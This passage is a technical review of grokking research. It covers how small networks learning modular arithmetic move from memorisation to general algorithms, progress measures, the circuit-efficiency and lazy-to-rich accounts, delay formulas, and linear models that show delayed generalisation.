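McCracken and colleagues argue that all these solutions follow one template, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one find a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A prime such as 113 has no factors to use like this, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a set of candidates. In the example above, frequency 14 leaves 37, 45 and 53 as plausible answers, frequency 35 eliminates 45, and frequency 52 counts heavily against 53.

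Networks trained on addition modulo 66 give the comparison some support, because they favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66. But the template is broad enough to cover both the Clock and the Pizza, and to cover networks with four frequencies as well as networks with every possible frequency. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all the frequencies, while adding an embedding table or another layer cuts the number to a handful, for reasons McCracken and colleagues could not explain. Whether networks all learn "the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how much detail the description leaves out.

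The same problem arises when counting what a single network learned. Nanda's network can be said to have learned one thing, because it repeats the same method at five frequencies, or five things, because most neurons serve a single frequency and a researcher can remove one frequency while leaving the others in place. In the equal-weight example, 37 still has the highest score after frequency 14 is removed, with 4 points compared with about 2.5 for the next-highest answer.

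Counting the algorithm as several parts fits the evidence better than counting it as one unit, because some of the parts can solve some problems without the rest. Zhong's fixed-attention network solved a third of its problems with one circle and nine-tenths with three. If anything here is all-or-nothing, it would be a single frequency, but even that is doubtful, because frequency 14 alone uses 44 neurons whose contributions add up.

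## Progress measures: what changes before test accuracy jumps

After Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds numbers, they checked how much of that method was already present in copies saved earlier in training. They used progress measures, which are quantities that start changing earlier than test accuracy, change more smoothly, and are causally linked to its jump. They took the idea from earlier research on parity tasks.

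### Splitting the output into two parts

For each candidate answer, the network's logits over all possible input pairs (a, b) form a 113 by 113 table. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of waves across a and b, so a researcher can delete some of the waves and recompute the loss from the rest.

- Restricted loss keeps a constant and, for each key frequency, the four products of waves in a and b that combine into the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b). That makes 20 wave terms in all. To compute it, Nanda and colleagues set everything else to zero and measured the loss again.
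- Excluded loss does the opposite. It removes the key frequencies, keeps everything else, and uses only the training data.

The general algorithm produces its answers entirely from waves at the key frequencies, so removing those frequencies destroys it. Memorised answers need not follow any particular wave, so Nanda and colleagues expected memorisation to be spread thinly over all the frequencies and to stay mostly intact when a few were removed. Restricted loss therefore tracks how well the general algorithm would do alone, and excluded loss tracks how well the network would do on its training examples without that algorithm. We would learn little from excluded loss on test data, where memorisation doesn't help.

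Suppose that, for a pair the network has not trained on, the key frequencies put the right answer's logit 6 points above every other, which on its own would give that answer a probability of 78%. The memorised part of the network also contributes to the logits, and for an unfamiliar pair its contributions are arbitrary. If it puts one wrong answer 10 points ahead of the right one, the network chooses that wrong answer. If weight decay then halves the memorised part and the key frequencies' contribution stays the same, the wrong answer gains only 5 points and the network chooses the right one.

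Nanda and colleagues also tracked two simpler quantities. The first is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of the frequency strengths in the embedding table and in the matrix that turns neuron outputs into logits. It is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a few have almost all the strength. For example, it would be 0.91 if five of the 56 frequencies were equally strong and the rest had zero strength. The second is the sum of squared weights, which falls as weight decay shrinks the weights.

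### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

These measures divide the run into three phases:

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat and low | Low |
| Test loss | High | Flat and high | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
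| Gini coefficient | Almost flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | Rises | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |

In the first phase, removing the key frequencies makes no difference to the fall in training loss, so the network must be fitting its examples some other way. The second phase is the most informative. Excluded loss rises throughout, while training loss and test loss both stay flat for 8,000 epochs. The network still gets its training examples right, but it increasingly uses the key frequencies to do so, a change that the training and test loss curves don't show.

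Surprisingly, test accuracy jumps only in the third phase, after the network has found the general algorithm. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies from the logits before the jump, the network could solve many unfamiliar problems that it otherwise got wrong. It had been getting them wrong partly because the memorised solution was still interfering. Weight decay then removed that solution, which was no longer needed.

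Nanda and colleagues conclude that during grokking a general mechanism gradually strengthens and the network then loses the memorised one, so the change is not a sudden shift. Four more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases. All finished memorising by about epoch 1,400 but reached the later phases at different times. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the network never generalised, which suggests that the general mechanism did not form.

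In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended both measures to networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, such as the reorderings of several objects. Test performance again jumped during cleanup, after restricted loss had started to fall.

### How gradual the build-up was

For thousands of epochs, this network relied partly on memorisation and partly on the general algorithm, shifting smoothly from the first to the second. This is strong evidence that its learning was not all-or-nothing.

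The evidence that the circuit was complete before the jump is weaker. Nanda and colleagues write that the circuit forms "well before" grokking, but restricted loss only started to fall in the second phase and kept falling in the third, so the general mechanism was still improving while test accuracy rose. Restricted loss also bends where grokking begins, which means that the general mechanism develops continuously but at an uneven rate, and that the jump doesn't come only from removing memorised material.

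The paper's appendix gives some evidence against the possibility that the smooth curve averages over five discrete acquisitions, one for each key frequency. Nanda and colleagues plotted the strength of each frequency in the logits over training and, separately, the loss after removing each one. The strength of each frequency grew smoothly, and the curves bent at the boundaries between the phases. If the network had acquired the frequencies one at a time, each should have shown a step at a different time.

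Networks can learn frequencies one at a time under other conditions. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 20 from inputs made of three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest wave first and then the others in turn. In Nanda's set-up, the inputs contain every frequency in equal strength, so none has this advantage.

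With equal inputs, the process looks more like elimination. He et al. found that several frequencies compete within each neuron during training. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) reports that the frequencies most likely to survive in the embedding are those that happen to start with a strong signal or a large gradient. The few clear frequencies in the final network come from a mixture that was present at the start of training.

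### Measures that depend on knowing the answer

Nanda and colleagues had to analyse the finished network before they could compute restricted and excluded loss, because both measures depend on its key frequencies. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

Part of this problem is easily solved by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the highest value, which doesn't require knowing the final five. Nanda and colleagues report that this version gives broadly similar curves. But it still requires knowing that the network will use waves, and what kind.

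Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, tested how much the order of the answers matters, using 60 small transformers that learned multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113. The answers can be listed in numerical order or as successive powers of one number, which turns multiplication into addition. Sivasankar averaged each neuron's output over all problems with the same answer, then measured how many neurons shared the same strongest frequency under each order, keeping everything else the same.

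With a modulus of 97, the reading in order of powers passed a fixed threshold before grokking in all 20 networks, by an average of 1,745 steps, while the reading in numerical order did so in only three. A researcher who had looked for waves in numerical order would usually have concluded that the neurons became organised after the jump. The fixed threshold somewhat favoured the reading in order of powers, but that reading still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks at each modulus when Sivasankar required both readings to rise by the same amount.

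The Gini coefficient has a similar weakness. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout instead of weight decay. These networks reached accuracies of about 99.6% or better, but the Gini coefficients of their embeddings were 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for networks trained with weight decay. A low Gini coefficient doesn't mean a network has failed to generalise.

### A task with almost no visible build-up

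*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) reports a task on which restricted loss gave almost no warning of the jump in test accuracy. An MLP receives two integers from 0 to 47 and must decide whether they have the same parity. The correct answers for all pairs form a chessboard pattern, so Lin and Wang computed restricted loss by keeping only that pattern in the output.

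In the four runs analysed, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau, which lasted thousands of epochs, and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. The corresponding pattern in the last hidden layer also stayed close to zero until the network generalised. On these measures, the network acquired the rule about as suddenly as its test scores suggest. This is the best evidence against treating gradual build-up as a general feature of grokking.

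Lin and Wang's result calls for caution because they chose runs with long plateaus and sharp jumps, and only 105 of 1,000 runs met their criteria. They also looked for the pattern in the last of four hidden layers, so useful structure might have formed in an earlier layer.

Another experiment suggests that the network does change during the plateau. Lin and Wang raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the size and direction of the change in weight decay had no consistent effect. Later in the plateau, the network generalised sooner after larger increases and later after larger decreases. This ordering was in place about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, although the overall size of the weights had barely changed.

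The result does not show what the network had learned by then. The method is also impractical as a warning, because Lin and Wang had to continue training each altered network until it generalised to find the effect of the change. They trained 3,310 altered copies for a single original run.

### Changes that continue after the jump

The embedding table can keep changing after test accuracy jumps. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the table's effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions it makes substantial use of. In MLPs learning modular arithmetic, the effective rank kept falling for more than 10,000 steps after the network generalised, and its value at the jump was three to five times its final value. In transformers trained to convergence, the value at the jump was only 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value.

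Such a reading can also fail to distinguish networks that later turn out very different. Truong held the overall size of the weights at slightly different levels in different networks. At the jump, two neighbouring settings gave similar effective ranks, about 46 and 48. With further training, the first fell only to about 42, while the second fell to about 12. The first setting was a borderline case in which the network only partly generalised.

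How much a network still changes after the jump depends on its design. In a transformer without LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales the numbers passing through each layer, 87% of the fall in effective rank had happened by the time of the jump. With LayerNorm, the figure was 25%. Nanda's network had no LayerNorm, so its internal changes may have been further along than usual when test accuracy rose.

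Truong's finding weakens the idea that a network acquires a finished concept when test accuracy jumps. The algorithm may still have been complete by then, since a network can store the same method more compactly without changing its answers.

### Attempts to predict the jump

Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when grokking would happen. They had no general rule for how far a progress measure must move before test accuracy jumps. They also called for measures that do not depend on the task, since analysing even one small network took a lot of manual work.

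Researchers have since proposed many:

- *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) uses dropout on a trained network and finds that the variance of its test accuracy rises before it generalises.
- Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tracks a "defect" in the way the loss varies around the current weights. The warning comes when the defect exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum of 20.
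- Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, compares the distances between classes in the network's internal representations with the distances within them.
- *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) presents metrics that reveal hidden progress on parity, modular addition and group operations without using the structure of any of them, though they are harder to interpret as a result.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) combines a general measure, an entropy, with one specific to arithmetic, a score for how closely the network's representation matches Fourier waves. Over five runs, the entropy fell steadily before test accuracy jumped, while the Fourier score rose from about 0.25 to 0.62. The jump came at step 14,260 on average. This agrees with Nanda's picture of a long, gradual build-up.

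Measures that work on one task can fail on another. In Nanda's run, for example, the overall size of the weights began to fall thousands of epochs before the jump. In Lin and Wang's parity runs, it stayed within about 4% of its starting level for most of the plateau. According to Golwala, it usually shifts at or after the jump.

A signal that always comes before the jump may still be useless for predicting it. Sivasankar points out that in all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorised its training data before it generalised, and on average it did so before its neurons became organised. If coming earlier were enough, memorisation would be the better warning. A useful signal should also come earlier in runs that generalise earlier, and neuron organisation barely did. The rank correlation between when the neurons became organised and when the network generalised was 0.18, where 1 would mean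 that the runs reached both stages in exactly the same order. An earlier version of the paper presented neuron organisation as a cause and a predictor of grokking, but Sivasankar withdrew both claims.

Howe (2026) argues in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that researchers should judge these signals as forecasts, by fixing the prediction rule in advance, testing it on new runs, and counting false alarms in networks that never generalise. Most earlier studies did none of this, although Truong describes a 2026 study that weighed false alarms against the length of the warning.

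Howe tested forecasts of grokking on 466 runs that used either modular arithmetic or the MNIST digit images. On MNIST, a forecast that combined several measures gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before generalisation, and raised no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. A version fixed in advance also worked on new runs. This shows that researchers can predict grokking under familiar training conditions.

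The forecast failed when Howe changed those conditions. In some runs, Howe held the overall size of the weights at a level where ordinary networks never generalise. A forecast based on weight size then gave no warning, and the combined forecast failed too. A simpler measure of what the network represented still gave warning 4,400 to 16,400 steps ahead, but it was more prone to false alarms.

Howe's results on arithmetic were worse. Some of these networks had formed the right internal structure, but something else prevented them from generalising. They looked further advanced than successful networks did just before the jump, and no forecast could keep false alarms to 5%. This matters for Nanda's account because it suggests that a network can have a general mechanism without the jump following. Another method seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation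 test and turned out to detect mainly Howe's changes to the training conditions.

Some differences in timing can be predicted before training starts. In the September study, Ootani varied how much a symbol's meaning as the first number in a sum differed from its meaning as the second. In the smallest networks, the median time to generalise was 700 epochs when the meanings matched and 14,200 when they were four swaps apart. The mismatch had a rank correlation of at least 0.75 with the time to generalise at each of the three network sizes, but it can't predict differences between runs on the same task. Rounding errors also limit forecasts for single runs, because at this scale they can determine whether a network generalises.

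## Why memorisation comes first: competition between two solutions

The phases of memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup describe what happened in Nanda's network, but they don't explain why training produced a second solution when the memorised one already got every training example right, or why it didn't produce the better solution first. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the switch to the size of the weights each solution needs.

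### What each solution costs

A network that gets every training example right can still lower its loss by enlarging its logits. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay opposes, so training approaches a balance between lowering the loss and keeping the weights small. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If a network contains two circuits that both fit the training data, it can produce the same logits with smaller weights by relying more on the more efficient one, so training with weight decay pushes it to do so.

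A memorising circuit has to store something for nearly every example, so it needs more weight as the training set grows. A general circuit already gets the added examples right and needs no more weight than before. Suppose that memorising costs 2 units of squared weight per example and the general rule costs 3,000 units in total:

| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of the general rule |
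|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 |

The penalties on the two circuits cross at 1,500 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Doubling the weight decay would double both penalties, so the critical dataset size would stay the same.

These totals determine where training ends up but not which circuit forms first. With 4,000 examples, a network that memorises quickly will reach the 8,000-unit solution and only later move to the 3,000-unit one. Grokking therefore has a third condition. A general circuit must exist and need fewer units, and the network must also learn it more slowly than it memorises. Varma and colleagues leave open why the general circuit is slower to learn.

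They used a small simulation to check that the three conditions are enough to produce grokking. It contained two ready-made lookup tables: a general table that was right on every problem, and another that was right on the training problems and confidently wrong elsewhere. Training adjusted only how strongly each table affected the output. When the general table needed smaller weights than the other to produce the same output but strengthened more slowly, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the general table needed larger weights, the test loss never fell, and when both tables strengthened at the same speed, there was no delay. Real networks have to build their circuits, so the simulation can't show that real networks meet the three conditions.

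### Measuring the costs

Varma and colleagues measured how much weight real networks need to memorise by training one-layer transformers on addition tables filled with random answers, which contain no rule to learn. For the general circuit, they used networks in which the waves of the trigonometric method made up more than 95% of the size of the logits. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed more weight to produce a logit of a given size, but the general networks did not. The weight needed also varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising circuits needed less than some general ones, so the critical training set size must differ from run to run.

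*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) measured how hard it is to memorise by counting training steps instead of weights. Its transformers compared two five-letter strings by filling in a table of 36 scores according to a fixed rule. Each correct answer also included four random binary digits, which the networks could only memorise. With more training examples, the networks took longer to learn the random digits, which fits the idea that memorising becomes harder.

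However, memorisation did not always come first. With larger training sets, the networks fitted the 36 rule-based scores before the four random digits, and they began to generalise while still memorising. They also reached high accuracy on new problems fastest with a medium-sized training set, and more slowly with the largest ones. Circuit efficiency alone doesn't predict this slowdown, since more data should only make the general rule more efficient relative to memorisation.

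### Taking data away from a network that has generalised

If a general circuit survives because it is more efficient than memorisation, a network should lose it when the training set becomes small enough that memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect before testing for it and named it ungrokking. They trained networks to perfect accuracy on the full addition table modulo 113, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining training examples stayed at 100%.

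These networks lost accuracy without seeing any new examples, unlike networks that forget old tasks while training on new ones. The loss depended sharply on how many examples remained and hardly at all on the strength of weight decay, as the efficiency argument predicts. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks involving modular arithmetic or reordering objects, and most showed the same pattern.

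Ungrokking is also evidence about why there is a minimum amount of data. The efficiency argument explains why a network that already has the evenly spaced structure would lose it, whereas the theory of Liu and colleagues explains only why a new network can't find that structure from too few sums.

The result is consistent with the experiments in which weight decay largely determined whether networks generalised at all. Those runs stopped after a fixed number of steps, and stronger weight decay makes the switch happen sooner. Varma and colleagues instead measured where networks settle when given enough time.

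### Partial generalisation near the critical size

Near the critical size, the two circuits need about the same total squared weight to produce the same output, and a network might settle on either one or on a mixture. The outcome depends on how a circuit's output grows with its weights. In the simulation, multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ, so an output of size w needs squared weight proportional to w^(2/κ). Suppose two equally efficient circuits must produce a total output of 1, and either alone would need 1 unit of squared weight. With κ = 1.2, the value in the simulation, splitting the output equally needs about 0.63 units, so a mixture needs less than a single circuit. With κ = 4, an equal split needs about 1.41 units, so a single circuit needs less. The theory therefore allows both all-or-nothing outcomes and lasting mixtures.

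To see which occurs, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 additions. At least six generalised only partially, which the researchers call semi-grokking, and one of these settled at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network, trained on 1,532 additions, reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%.

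These plateaus are direct evidence against the all-or-nothing part of the discrete-learning claim, which requires half-learned states to be brief. They are also rare, and Varma and colleagues had to search for them in a narrow range of dataset sizes. But their rarity is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems, because accuracy changes steeply with the balance between the two circuits. In the ungrokking runs, the logit from the general circuit, relative to that from memorisation, changed smoothly with dataset size over six orders of magnitude. Most of that range gives an accuracy near 0% or 100%, so a network with a graded mixture of the two solutions usually performs as if it had only one.

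Learning could still be discrete if a network at 55% accuracy has completely learned one small unit but lacks the next. Varma and colleagues similarly suggest that each rise in accuracy marks a new, more efficient general circuit, but they did not identify the circuits. The units would also have to be smaller than modular addition, and the smooth mixing with memorised answers would remain.

The same runs weaken the idea of a single critical size. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalised kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. A network's final accuracy therefore depends on its starting state as well as the amount of data. Varma and colleagues call the critical size an oversimplified concept.

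### Making other tasks grok

If grokking comes from a close competition between memorising and learning a general rule, choosing the right amount of data should produce it on other tasks. Nanda and Lieberum had already done this in 2022. They began with small tasks on which a transformer shows a phase change even with plentiful data, such as adding five-digit numbers or predicting a repeated stretch of a random sequence. With a constant supply of new examples, training loss and test loss dropped together, so there was no grokking. When they limited the data and added weight decay, the network memorised first and test loss dropped much later.

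The network learned to generalise five-digit addition from just 700 of the 10 billion possible pairs of numbers. This addresses one doubt about the original experiments, where networks trained on a large share of a small table and might have been filling gaps between known cells.

Nanda and Lieberum explained the pattern much as Varma and colleagues later did, by arguing that memorisation becomes more complex as data increase while the general rule stays the same. They also proposed that the general circuit is slow to start forming because each part helps little until the others are in place. On this view, grokking is an ordinary phase change that memorisation hides for a time. Their experiments support this view for a handful of small tasks, but they found the amount of data that produced grokking in each task by trial and error. The experiments show that grokking can be produced deliberately,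 but they don't show that it is common otherwise.

### Old features first, new features later

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay without any difference in cost. A network can sometimes fit its training data with very small changes to its weights. Its output then follows the approximation

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

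where x is the input, w₀ the starting weights, w the current weights, and ∇f the list of slopes that give the effect of each weight on the output. The slopes act as fixed features, and training only chooses how much of each to use. Researchers call this lazy training. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the slopes, so the network learns new features.

Scaling up a model's output makes training lazier, as a model with one weight shows. Let the output be α(w² − 1), with w starting at 1 and a target of 2. If α is 1, w has to rise to about 1.73, and the slope 2αw rises by 73%. If α is 100, w only has to reach about 1.01, and the slope rises by only about 1%.

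Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking happens when a network starts with features that suit the task badly and is slow to change them. It fits the training examples with those features, generalises poorly, and learns better features only later. In their main example, the input is D numbers and the answer is the square of one weighted sum of them. Generalising takes on the order of D² examples with the starting features, but only on the order of D if the network learns the right weighted sum. Grokking can occur between these amounts. The network never generalised with 50 examples, generalised late with 120, and generalised without delay with 500.

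In this example they could also split the test error into parts and track each one. The error first rose because the network fitted straight-line patterns that did not hold for new inputs. It fell once the weights began to line up with the correct sum. The late improvement therefore came from learning the sum, whereas in Nanda's network it came partly from removing what the network had memorised.

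Kumar and colleagues trained a network on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and it still grokked. This result is the most important one for the comparison with Varma and colleagues because the overall size of the network's weights grew throughout, so a move to a solution with smaller weights cannot explain the switch.

Changing α alone lengthened or removed the delay, both in this network and in the transformer Nanda and colleagues had studied. The delay changed continuously with α, so it is hard to treat as a fixed property of the concept the network learns.

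### A formula for the delay

Neither account gives the length of the delay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived a formula for networks trained with weight decay:

T_grok − T_mem = Θ( (1/γ) · ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²) )

T_mem is the step at which the network has memorised the training data, and T_grok is the step at which it has generalised. ‖θ_mem‖² is the sum of its squared weights at T_mem, and ‖θ_post‖² is the same sum after it has generalised. The rate γ is the learning rate times the weight decay for plain gradient descent, and at least that product for AdamW. The symbol Θ means the formula gives the delay only up to a constant factor.

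The reasoning is that weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction per step, and the delay is how long they take to shrink from the memorising solution's level to the general solution's. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and a tenfold difference in squared weights, the expression inside the Θ is about 2,300 steps. Networks in this setting took about 1,000. A factor of two is expected because shrinking every weight by 0.1% shrinks its square by about 0.2%.

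Truong and colleagues tested the formula on 293 runs. Across 49 runs with different moduli, the predicted and measured delays correlated at 0.91. All networks generalised at weight decays from 0.1 to 1. None did within 15,000 steps at 0.01 or below, where the weights hardly shrank, and none did at 5, where weight decay kept the weights small from the start. Fifteen networks that learned a parity task had larger weights at the end than when they first fitted the data, and they showed no delay, as the theory requires.

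The formula predicted the delay less accurately when the learning rate changed. By the formula, reducing the learning rate to a twentieth should lengthen the delay about twentyfold if the weight ratio stays the same, but the average time to generalise rose from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of roughly 120.

The formula was also inaccurate for single runs, so it is more useful for comparing settings. When Truong and colleagues predicted the delay from the weights shortly after memorisation, the average error over 60 seeds was 34.6%, and 57 of the predictions were too long. The delays varied by only about 19% between seeds, so guessing the average of earlier runs would have been more accurate.

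### Where the accounts agree and what separates them

In all three accounts, a network quickly fits its data in one way and slowly changes to another. Kumar and colleagues accept two of Varma's three conditions. They treat lazy training as the memorising stage and feature learning as the slower, general one, but they reject the claim that the switch happens because the general solution is more efficient.

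Both descriptions can be true of the same run. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training in which a fast phase leads to the lazy solution, and a slow drift towards smaller weights then leads to the rich one. Weight decay can therefore move a network out of lazy training. An experiment by Kumar and colleagues on the modular-addition transformer supports this. Raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

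The accounts conflict most clearly over grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues call it the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, which would remove this limitation, but they did not test the idea. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also presents a model in which the delay persists without weight decay.

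In a different kind of counterexample, *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 107 to imitate the output probabilities of a "teacher" network that had already generalised modulo 113. With 20% of the table, normally trained networks had still not generalised after 30,000 steps. The imitating networks generalised quickly, even without weight decay, while their weights grew. This is further evidence that networks can generalise without their weights shrinking. It is weaker evidence about the critical dataset size, because the teacher's probabilities contain information that the answers alone do not.

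The lazy-to-rich account has exceptions too. Kumar and colleagues found that Nanda's transformer stopped behaving like a lazy network early in training and still grokked. They conclude that the transition is sufficient for the delay but not necessary. Other researchers have produced grokking in linear models, which have no new features to learn.

Most of these experiments let the size of the weights change during training. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held it constant by rescaling the weights after every step. Without this constraint, their networks generalised at nearly the same overall weight size each time. That size was not a threshold, because networks held above or below it also generalised. Within about 15% of the usual size, holding the weights 10% larger roughly doubled the time networks took to generalise. The effect changed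 in networks with LayerNorm, where rescaling the weights has less influence on the output.

This rules out the simplest reading of the delay formula, in which a network must wait for its weights to shrink to a particular level. Varma's and Kumar's explanations both remain possible. With the total size fixed, a network can still shift weight from a circuit that needs more of it to one that needs less for the same output, and larger weights also make training lazier. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) proposes another explanation, the size of each update relative to the weights. That effect seems too weak to explain this result, since 10% larger weights make each relative update only about 9% smaller, and changing the learning rate itself altered the delay only about twofold.

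Ungrokking is the best evidence for circuit efficiency over the lazy-to-rich account. A network that has generalised has already learned its new features, and the move from lazy to rich training doesn't explain why it should lose them when some training examples are removed. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey still describes circuit efficiency as the account that predicted ungrokking and semi-grokking. Varma and colleagues tested those predictions only in networks trained with weight decay, so the results support circuit efficiency only for such networks.

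## Jumps in accuracy without a new concept: linear models, thresholds and time axes

A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. It has no hidden layers, so it can't build new features or learn a multi-step algorithm, but some linear models still grok.

### A linear model that groks

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear student model to copy a linear teacher model with random weights. Each input was a list of 1,000 random numbers, and the loss was the average squared difference between the two models' outputs. They defined accuracy as the share of student outputs whose squared error was below a small tolerance, ε.

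The student's test loss lags behind its training loss because a limited set of training inputs varies more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent corrects the student's errors slowly in directions where the training inputs vary little. Those leftover errors barely affect the training loss, but new inputs vary equally in all directions, so the errors count fully in the test loss. If λ is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples, and λ is below 1, then late in training

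L_test ≈ L_train / (1 − √λ)²

Both losses shrink roughly in proportion to e^(−4η(1−√λ)²t), where η is the learning rate and t the number of steps. The delay is the time the test loss needs to catch up:

delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

With a learning rate of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, this gives a delay of about 41 steps. With about 1,100 examples, the delay is about 56,000 steps and the test loss is about 380 times the training loss. With fewer than 1,000 examples, the training inputs don't vary at all in some directions, and without weight decay the student never corrects its errors there.

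The lag makes the rise in test accuracy late, and the tolerance makes it look abrupt. The student's errors on new inputs follow a bell curve whose variance is the test loss L, so the share of errors within the tolerance is erf(√(ε/2L)), where erf is a standard function for the area in the middle of a bell curve. Suppose the test loss falls tenfold every 1,000 steps:

| Step | Test loss divided by ε | Test accuracy |
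|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 8% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 25% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 99.8% |

Accuracy rises by about 7 points in the first 2,000 steps and by about 75 points in the last 2,000, although the loss shrinks by the same factor every 1,000 steps. A tolerance a hundred times stricter would delay the whole rise by 2,000 steps. Levi and colleagues call grokking in this model "an artifact of the definition of accuracy", since nothing changes in the student when its loss crosses the tolerance ε. The abruptness is an artifact in this sense, but the lag between the two losses is real and doesn't depend on the tolerance.

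### Other ways to get a delay

The delay can also appear in the squared loss itself, without any tolerance. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved this in *To Grok Grokking* for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Their model has more weights than training examples, so many combinations of weights have no effect on the training outputs. These combinations keep their random starting values, which cause errors on new inputs until weight decay shrinks them.

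In the simplest case Xu and colleagues consider, the correct output is zero for every input. Each training step then multiplies the idle combinations by 1 minus the product of learning rate and weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.001, their contribution to the test loss takes about 115,000 steps to fall tenfold. Weaker weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long. So a model can grok a task that contains no pattern to discover. A two-layer ReLU network trained on the same task had a similar delay, which they attribute to the training conditions rather than to anything special about deep learning.

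A delay in generalization can also come mostly from the choice of test examples. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) trained a linear model to divide a square, 10 units wide, into two classes with a straight line. If one class has more training points close to the border than the other, the line drifts off centre and returns very slowly. Shifting the line by 0.01 units misclassifies only about 0.14% of ordinary test points, but half of a test set drawn from within 0.01 units of the border. The model reached full accuracy on ordinary test points within about 100 epochs. On the points near the border, its accuracy rose, dipped, and recovered only after about 100,000 epochs. Vedantam and colleagues write that this is not grokking in its usual form.

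Several other simple models have delays. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes a model whose delay requires neither weight decay nor rounding errors. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves, and reports that adding irrelevant inputs lengthens the delay.

The model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* is an intermediate case because it does learn something. One of its inputs always reveals the right answer but is very small, and the others are noise. The model quickly fits the training examples using the noise, then slowly learns to use the informative input. Its test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖w‖), where θ is the contribution of the informative input, ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights on the noise, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For 95% accuracy, θ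 must be at least 1.64 times ‖w‖.

When there are nearly as many noise inputs as training examples (for example, 395 noise inputs and 400 examples), accuracy can stay below 95% long after θ comes close to its ideal value of 1, because the weights on the noise inputs are still too large. If weight decay is too strong, accuracy may never reach 95%, even though θ still approaches 1. So even in this simple model, the jump in accuracy and the learning of the useful feature are separate events.

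### Why modular addition is different

These models show that a late jump in test accuracy is not, by itself, evidence that a network has found a concept or an algorithm. Networks that learn modular addition may still have found one.

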